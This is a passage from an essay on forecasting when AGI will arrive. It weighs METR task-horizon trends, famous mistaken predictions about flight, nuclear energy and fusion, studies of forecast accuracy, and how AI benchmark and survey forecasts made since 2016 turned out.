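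The speed could also increase, because AI now does some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. After reading the report, Tom Davidson lowered his estimate of how far AI had to go before it could automate AI research, and raised his estimate of how fast it was getting there (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He still thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow progress later. Small changes in speed add up, so a work year is 17 months away if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 29 months away if each takes 10% more.

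#### Work that nobody can score automatically

The results must also carry over to work unlike METR's tasks. A computer can mark most of those tasks, which may make progress on them unusually fast, as with mathematical proofs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

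METR's November tests included some work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But models are improving. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

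A lower level of ability would delay the date but not necessarily change the trend. METR had earlier found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts them 19 to 24 months behind at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The gap was similar for physical tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes for making coffee and two to three hours for software.

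A lower *speed* would be much more serious, and there is some evidence of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents performed on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They were good at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

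Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. If both were growing at the same speed, real work would be about two years behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, so the gap was widening.

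This is the best current evidence for the objection based on the remaining gap and the speed of progress, because it concerns real work and includes a rate of progress. But it covers only a few months at one company. The 80% figure also depends on which tasks people give the AI, and some may be tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

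#### What a 2,000-hour horizon would mean

Even if the trend continues and carries over to other work, nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI. A 2,000-hour task is a single project that would take one person a year. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. Most jobs consist of much shorter tasks, so an AI might be able to do those jobs long before its horizon reached 2,000 hours. On the other hand, METR's human testers are like new employees who know nothing about the project, and an experienced employee could do the same work faster. A 50% success rate would also be unacceptable in most jobs.

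A forecaster needs at least three probabilities. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that the trend on METR's chart continues until autumn 2028, a 40% chance that, if it does, it also holds for work that computers can't mark, and a 50% chance that such a system would count as AGI. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of AGI by that date by this route. A sceptic who puts them at 40%, 10% and 30% gets 1.2%. The two disagree most about whether skill at work that computers can mark carries over to other work, and a longer run of data from real workplaces would do more to settle that than another doubling on METR's chart.

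## Past forecasts of flight, nuclear energy and other technologies

When calculations like these leave room for disagreement, people on both sides cite past forecasts. Optimists quote experts who said that flight or nuclear energy was far away shortly before it arrived, while sceptics quote the physicists who have been promising fusion power since the 1950s. These stories are mostly true, but people have embellished several of them, and the details matter because they show which premise was wrong.

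### Simon Newcomb's case against the flying machine

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of the leading American astronomers of his day, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in *McClure's Magazine*. He based much of his argument on geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Small machines therefore have the advantage. Newcomb expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

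A machine that carried a person would need "some new metal or some new force". Newcomb even described the metal. A sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick had to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. (Aluminium comes close on weight, at about 1.1 tonnes, but a sheet that thin would flop.)

Newcomb also argued that the long failure to achieve flight might mean it was impossible. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle before finally proving that the problem has no solution. He rejected the optimists' usual reply, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", as a bad inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found.

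Newcomb returned to the subject in a weekly magazine, the *Independent*, on 22 October 1903. The famous sentence comes from the chapter on flying machines in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). According to his preface, the chapter is mainly the *Independent* article with parts of the earlier one. He considered it as certain as any physical fact that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wright brothers flew exactly eight weeks after the *Independent* article, before the book was published.

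Newcomb was soon mocked. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about the pilot Harry Atwood's 1911 journey, recalled that Newcomb had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity". He had been more careful than that. Today in Science History quotes his 1903 article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. The book's wording is only "not impossible". His objection was that the materials and engines of 1903 were not enough.

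So the false premise was that an ingredient was missing. The Wrights used wood, cotton cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine made in their bicycle shop. They didn't need a metal sheet as stiff as a board, because they braced two light wings against each other with struts and wires, like the sides of a bridge. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. He admitted this when the inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that one could combine many small lifting surfaces instead of enlarging one. He also discussed only steam and electric power, although petrol engines had been driving cars since the 1880s.

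Newcomb also pointed out that a flying machine stays up only while it moves fast, and asked of its pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" The Wrights had already found a way in 1900, when they repeatedly landed a glider on sand at twenty miles an hour without hurting the pilot or the machine.

The longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered only 852 feet, so his claim could still be defended as one about long distances. But the Wrights flew 24 miles in October 1905, and he reprinted the claim the next year.

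### One million to ten million years

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on its first attempt with a man aboard. Two days later, the *New York Times* published an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". EAA, an association of amateur aircraft builders, quotes the editorial's central calculation in *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*. The editorial reasoned that if evolution needs a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, and ten thousand for a bird that starts with no wings, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

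The editorial was a joke at Langley's expense, not a serious forecast. But it has the same form as any estimate that divides the remaining gap by a speed of progress. The result is ridiculous because it uses the speed of evolution, which depends on random variation, while engineers can decide what to try next.

Langley crashed again on 8 December. Two days later, the newspaper offered sober advice in a second editorial, hoping he would stop wasting his time and money on flying machines, since "Life is short" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). The Wrights flew within a week of that editorial.

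This editorial relied on repeated failures, all of them by Langley's team. Langley had a much more powerful engine than the Wrights but no pilot who had practised controlling the machine in the air, while the Wrights had spent four years working on control. His crashes were good evidence about his own design but not about theirs. The editorial may even have been right as advice to Langley, who never succeeded.

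### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright's mistake is harder to explain, because he knew more about flying than almost anyone alive. He described it in Paris on 5 November 1908, while accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. According to Great Aviation Quotes, he said that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid predictions ever since.

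Accounts of the prediction differ on the number of years. In another account by Wilbur, reprinted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the prediction as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports both of these versions. Wilbur was pessimistic in all three versions, but none is a considered estimate that anyone could score.

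Wilbur Wright had reasons to be gloomy in 1901. The brothers' wings produced much less lift than the standard formula predicted. Their best glide that year covered 389 feet, and the engineer Octave Chanute assured them that nobody had done better. But Wilbur compared their progress with how far they still had to go, and considered the experiments a failure.

He was right that the gap was large but misjudged how long it would take to close. Much of the trouble came from errors in the published figures for air pressure on wings. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box, a fan and a gas engine, and tested more than two hundred wing shapes in about two months. They used the new measurements to design wings that worked. Before those tests, nobody could have told from the glider's poor performance whether the problem would take two months or fifty years to fix.

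Within weeks of his gloomy remark, Wilbur analyzed the problem of flight in a speech to engineers in Chicago. *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter from a history of aviation, quotes him dividing it into three parts: wings that can hold the machine up, an engine that can drive it, and a way to balance and steer it in the air. He thought two of these were already partly solved. An engineer in the audience could have learned more from that list than from his guess about the date.

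### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that splitting atoms was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and that anybody who hoped to run machines on it "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the next day's report in *The Times*.

Newspapers simplified Rutherford's remark at once. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. A version of the remark in Today in Science History refers to "these atoms", which suggests a narrower claim about the experiments he had just described.

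Those experiments fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge, so they repel each other and most protons miss. If each hit releases a hundred times the energy of one proton, but only one proton in ten million hits a nucleus, the energy released is a hundred-thousandth of the energy put in. Rutherford was right that this method would never run a power station.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, objected that even Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. It occurred to Szilard as he crossed a street that if some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After eighty steps, about a million billion billion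 nuclei would be splitting.

Rutherford's conclusion therefore assumed, without defending it, that no other way of splitting atoms would work better. Szilard thought of a better way almost immediately.

But Szilard's idea was less complete than the legend suggests. He knew of no element that behaved as he needed. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and the device it described would not have worked. The missing discovery came in December 1938, when the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nuclei had split roughly in half. On the evidence available in 1934, it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard's idea.

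Rutherford may also not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. One of Backreaction's readers found this hard to believe of an ambitious scientist. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public forecast is not evidence of how distant he thought nuclear energy was.

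### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939, soon after news of uranium fission reached New York, Szilard wanted to know what the physicist Enrico Fermi thought of a chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

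In March 1939, experiments by Szilard's group, Fermi's group and a team in France all showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, describes how Fermi and Szilard then studied together at Columbia University whether a chain reaction was feasible, and later worked together on the first reactor. Lanouette, in *Ideas by Szilard, physics by Fermi*, dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

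Yudkowsky is a little unfair to use Fermi as an example of an expert who couldn't see what was coming. Fermi gave a probability for one physical fact, and within weeks he had helped to measure it. One event also can't show that his ten per cent was too low, because events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. The argument against a chain reaction relied on a missing ingredient, which in this case was a property of uranium that a single experiment could reveal.

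Whether Rutherford was wrong about the timing depends on what counts as the technology's arrival. The first reactor ran nine years after his 1933 speech, but no reactor generated electricity until 1951. A listener who concluded in 1933 that nuclear electricity was at least fifteen years away would have been correct.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light nuclei, as happens in the Sun, rather than splitting heavy ones as nuclear power stations do. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion at very high temperatures, and their director, John Cockcroft, was 90% sure of it. By May they had withdrawn the claim because the neutrons they had detected came from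 a different process.

The most interesting forecast is a US government plan of July 1976, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*. Its planners gave a separate date for each of five levels of funding:

| Funding | Demonstration power plant |
|---|---|
| Held at about the existing level | Possibly never |
| Moderate growth | 2005 |
| Aggressive growth | 1998 |
| Accelerated growth | 1993 |
| As much as the programme could usefully spend | 1990 |

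In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration fusion plant by about 2000, but never provided the money. By the 1990s, US spending on magnetic fusion, adjusted for inflation, had fallen below the lowest level in the plan.

Supporters of fusion therefore say that the forecasters were right, since the money stopped and so did progress towards a power plant. The lack of a plant doesn't refute a forecast that depended on money nobody spent, but it doesn't confirm the other four dates either. In the early 1980s experimenters found that the hot gas in their machines lost heat faster when they heated it harder, which the planners had not allowed for. More money might have brought a plant by 2005, or it might have revealed more problems like that one.

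Sceptics who said in 1955, 1975 and 1995 that fusion power was at least twenty years away were right each time, even though research was progressing rapidly. The standard measure of progress, which multiplies the density of the hot gas by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat, rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Anyone who used that trend alone to predict when a fusion power station would be built would have chosen a date far too early. A power station needs a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in, and for decades no fusion machine did.

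An experiment first passed a version of that test on 5 December 2022, at the National Ignition Facility in California. Lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

As of December 2026, no fusion power station supplies a grid. The largest project, the international ITER reactor in France, will not generate electricity, and its 2024 schedule puts its main experiments with fusion fuel in 2039. Private companies are more hopeful. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power station in Virginia for the early 2030s. Helion began work in July 2025 on a site in Washington State for a plant that it has promised to Microsoft by 2028, before it had shown a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes. Sceptics used to be able to cite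 the absence of construction as a sign that fusion power was far away. That argument is now weaker, but the lack of net electricity is still a good reason to doubt the 2028 date.

Each attempt at fusion takes longer than each attempt at flight did. The Wrights could test two hundred wing shapes in two months, so a large error in their design didn't have to delay them long. The countries behind ITER agreed to build it in 2006 and expect their main results 33 years later. A large gap between what a technology can do and what it needs to do is weaker evidence of a long wait when each test is quick and cheap.

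### Two other long waits

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. People often misquote this as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. The first US trial began slightly late, in 1987, but more than forty years after the announcement there is still no licensed vaccine. The methods that had worked against other viruses were not enough, because HIV changes quickly and hides inside the cells that should fight it. A sceptic who said in 1984 that a needed idea was missing would have been right.

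In August 1969, weeks after the Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented the US government with a plan to land people on Mars in 1982. The government did not fund the plan, and nobody has gone. Like the fusion planners, von Braun was estimating the effort required, and other people treated his estimate as a forecast of when it would happen.

### Why famous mistakes can't settle the question

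The stories about Newcomb and Rutherford prove that a technology can look far away when it is near. They can't show how often a technology that looks far away is near. To find that out, somebody would have to take a large set of technologies, record what experts said about each one, and see which arrived within, say, ten years. The result would be a table with four cells. These numbers are invented, but they use the same rates as an earlier example, in which experts see 60% of near technologies and 95% of far ones as distant:

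| | Arrived within ten years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts said "far" | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| Experts said "near" | 40 | 45 | 85 |

Only 60 of the 915 technologies that experts called far arrived within ten years, or 6.6%. A collection of embarrassing quotations would contain only these 60 cases, which are in the first cell, so someone who read it might decide that "far" means nothing. The collection can't show how often the experts were wrong, because it would be the same if 60 technologies had failed to arrive in that time instead of 855, and half of those that experts called far had arrived.

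People who collect failed promises make the same mistake with the 45 cases in which experts said a technology was near and it did not arrive, such as fusion in 1955. Books rarely mention the 855 correct sceptics, because an engineer who said in 1900 that nobody would visit another planet for fifty years does not make an interesting story.

Experts will also look worse than they were if a historian picks the most eminent doubter after the technology has arrived. In 1903 Newcomb, a great astronomer who had never built a glider, thought that flight needed a new discovery, while Chanute and Bell were optimistic. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Szilard disagreed within days.

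### Studies of whole sets of forecasts

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by scoring every forecast in a list. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright examined the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Judges decided that fewer than half of the innovations had happened in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed this to the steady exponential improvement of the underlying components.

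The errors in the list tended to be optimistic, but a list like this can hardly err in any other direction. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counts as a success even if Kahn and Wiener expected it in 1999, and innovations they left out as too distant aren't counted. The study therefore tests only forecasts that a technology was near.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, compared forecasters' predicted dates with what happened. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Only two of the nine features examined had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and numerical methods were more accurate than expert judgment. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when it would happen.

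That even split is the best evidence against the idea that forecasters are always too optimistic or always too pessimistic. But nobody can measure the error in a forecast date until the event has happened, so a study of timing has to leave out technologies like fusion power or guess when they will arrive. Leaving them out removes some of the worst cases of optimism.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory asked experts to assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found the overall accuracy quite high. As in Albright's study, forecasts about handling information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects such as destroying targets. The laboratory funds long-term research, so it had some reason to want such forecasts to be useful, and the assessors used only public information.

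Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the record in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with. Getting eight of ten predictions for 2000 right is impressive if merely extending existing trends would have got three right, but not if it would have got nine. Without such a comparison, the "quite high" accuracy of the military forecasts may or may not be impressive.

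The research group AI Impacts studied how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by a hundred at once, the jump counted as a hundred years. The group found ten jumps of clearly more than a century on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

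The researchers searched for jumps, so their list has the same bias as a collection of famous mistakes and can't be used to estimate how rare jumps are. But it does show that extrapolating a trend can be badly wrong when the method changes. The power of explosives per kilogram had grown so slowly for centuries that extrapolating it in 1940 would have put the atomic bomb thousands of years away.

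## Forecasts about AI since 2016 and what happened

Forecasts about AI are easier to score than most of the older ones. Since 2016, researchers have collected many forecasts that include a date and a number, and enough of those dates have passed to check them. Forecasters underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in hospitals and on roads.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics that his group had built. The best AI model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%.

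Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record. Its members gave AI only about a one in four chance of doing that well by 2026. The contest forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the machine. Steinhardt's own forecasts a year later were much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the 2023 results for both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of the range he expected.

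The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and its AI specialists 8.6%.

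These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Their pessimism about AI therefore probably did not come only from a cautious temperament.

#### Surveys of AI researchers

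In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts in February 2023 and found them fairly good. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. Their forecasts would have scored worse if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer or shorter. AI had progressed faster than they expected at text and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics.

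Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time the forecasts were much less accurate. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, could do five of the tasks that AI had not managed before. The researchers surveyed had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | What happened |
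|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Done in 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Done in 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Done in 2022 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Done by 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not done by early 2023 |
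| Beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not done by early 2023 |

Alexander counts nine tasks that AI did earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that it did later. The lack of late tasks means little, because a forecast that AI would do something in 2027, for example, could not have proved too optimistic by 2023. The researchers' forecast of 2027 for poker is better evidence against them, because a machine had mastered the game three years before they answered.

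Alexander suspects that many forecasters chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than using any model of progress. Someone who always says "six years" for a moderately hard task looks prescient if it takes seven, but will be badly wrong if asked again in the year before it happens. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median task slipped by three years. It would not have slipped at all if forecasters had kept to the same date, and would have slipped by six years if they had kept predicting the same wait.

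The largest recent error concerned mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in 2026. However, a forecasting question's rules can delay its official answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a solution only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the proof. The median date of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

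Even people who expected rapid progress often underestimated it. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. That August he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. He says he had set his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster trend since, and the faster trend continued.

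Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. At the end of 2025, a panel of experts gave median forecasts that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving 5 of the 15 problems, and that four earlier models had together solved three.

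### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancies were at an all-time high.

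Hinton's forecast made a claim about machines and a claim about jobs. The claim about machines was partly right, because programs can match radiologists at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan. But each program typically covers only a few conditions, and radiologists also choose which scans to order, advise other doctors and talk to patients. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

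Car companies made more precise promises:

| Company and date of forecast | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless taxis without steering wheels, in large numbers, by 2021 | The company it had funded to develop them closed in 2022 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | First public rides in 2022; it stopped funding them in 2024 |
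| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, published by Fortune that month, reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

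Waymo's driverless taxis work, but they still don't drive everywhere people do. Waymo chooses which streets its cars use, and a car's software can request advice from a person in a remote office when it can't resolve a situation. In August 2025 the company had about 2,000 taxis, or 0.0007% of the vehicles in the United States. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. In 2023, Newman had used a construction site as an example of the rare situations that engineers discover late.

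A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared such technologies to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Their abilities build up faster than companies can deploy them, because companies have to deal with regulators in one city after another.

#### Missed dates for AGI

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Hinton's remark and two claims by heads of AI companies. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the one for Olympiad gold was correct. But the site tracks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate has the same selection bias as a book of famous mistakes.

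One of the missed forecasts later came true at one company, over a year late. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It was not doing so across the software industry by the end of that year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. Todd advises reading "within six months" from the head of an AI company as six to eighteen months.

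### From zero to 85% on ARC-AGI-2

Many arguments that AGI is distant have relied on a test that AI fails and people find easy. One such test is ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the designers' trials, each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

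That spring, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum listed scores of 0.0% for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, and said that a chart of them "would mostly just be a flat line". The sceptic concluded that the models had made little progress in general intelligence. Other readers objected that the announcement of the test gave a zero for only two of the seven, and that the current ranking put both slightly above zero. Scores then rose quickly:

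| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI's o1-pro and o3 | Under 5% |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 16% |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |

GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2 at almost everything, even though both are on the flat line. Improvement doesn't show up on a test if it is all below the level of the easiest question. A puzzle also counts as solved only if every square of the answer is right. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the model solves 0.1% of puzzles, and if it is 70%, only 3%. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Steady improvement at single steps therefore produces a flat line followed by a sudden rise,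 as with error rates and factoring in quantum computers.

One reader also noted a selection effect: designers often choose puzzles because current models fail at them. If so, a new test will start near zero whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, and the first score barely helps to tell which. The same reader thought that anyone who had used the models already knew they were weak at such puzzles.

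The zeros showed that the models could not do what most people can do without training, so the models weren't AGI under any definition that includes solving new puzzles. They also showed that skill at exams had not carried over to this kind of reasoning. The sceptic also wrote that even a score of 100% would not prove that a system was AGI. The proposed test of progress was whether models scored well "over the next several years", and they did so in eleven months.

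It is less clear how much the high scores mean. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, noticed that Gemini 3 used the right code numbers for the puzzles' colours without being told them. This suggests that its training data included similar puzzles. In the foundation's own 2025 competition, which kept the puzzles secret and allowed much less computing power, the winning program scored only 24%. In March 2026, the foundation released a third version of the test, made of small games with no instructions. The leading models at first scored under 1%.

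### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for money, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. This makes the test harder to dismiss as a puzzle. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

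Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It was correct to say in October 2025 that AI failed at 97.5% of freelance projects, but that figure was almost useless for predicting the following year.

Even with the new score, the best model fails at most of the projects. A client who can't tell in advance which ones it will get right has to check everything. The projects also come with complete instructions and files, so the index leaves out work in which a freelancer has to talk to the client or join a team.

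### Do benchmarks measure useful ability?

Sceptics reply that success on tests is weak evidence of general ability, and that if AI were close to doing human work, it would already be doing more of it. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on economic output or employment so far, and most forecasters predicted this correctly. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says that AI has begun to disrupt the workforce, starting with young workers.

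The best broad evidence about AI's ability comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 written tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations, and experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of how well AI did them. Performance rose gradually across most tasks. They found little sign of the large gains on a few tasks and lack of progress on the rest that one would expect if benchmark gains came only from narrow training.

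But the success rate did not rise very fast. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, it went from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Failures fell by about a quarter in those fifteen months, while scores on some benchmarks multiplied. The standard was also low, since the work only had to be minimally sufficient. If the trend continues, the best models will do most such tasks to that standard with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The study covers only tasks that somebody can set and complete in text, so we can't use it to judge the rest of a job.

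These results support a moderate form of the sceptics' reply, that benchmarks correctly show AI improving at ordinary work but exaggerate how fast. AI companies' income also counts against the idea that the tests measure nothing useful. According to Todd, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. However, a product can earn a lot without being generally intelligent, so revenue is better evidence of usefulness than of AGI.

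AI companies are the main exception to slow deployment. They need no regulator's permission to use their own models, and their staff know how to use them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of AI effort for every day of human work in November 2026. If AGI comes from such research, slow adoption of AI in hospitals and taxi fleets will do little to delay it.

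### What experts now say about AGI

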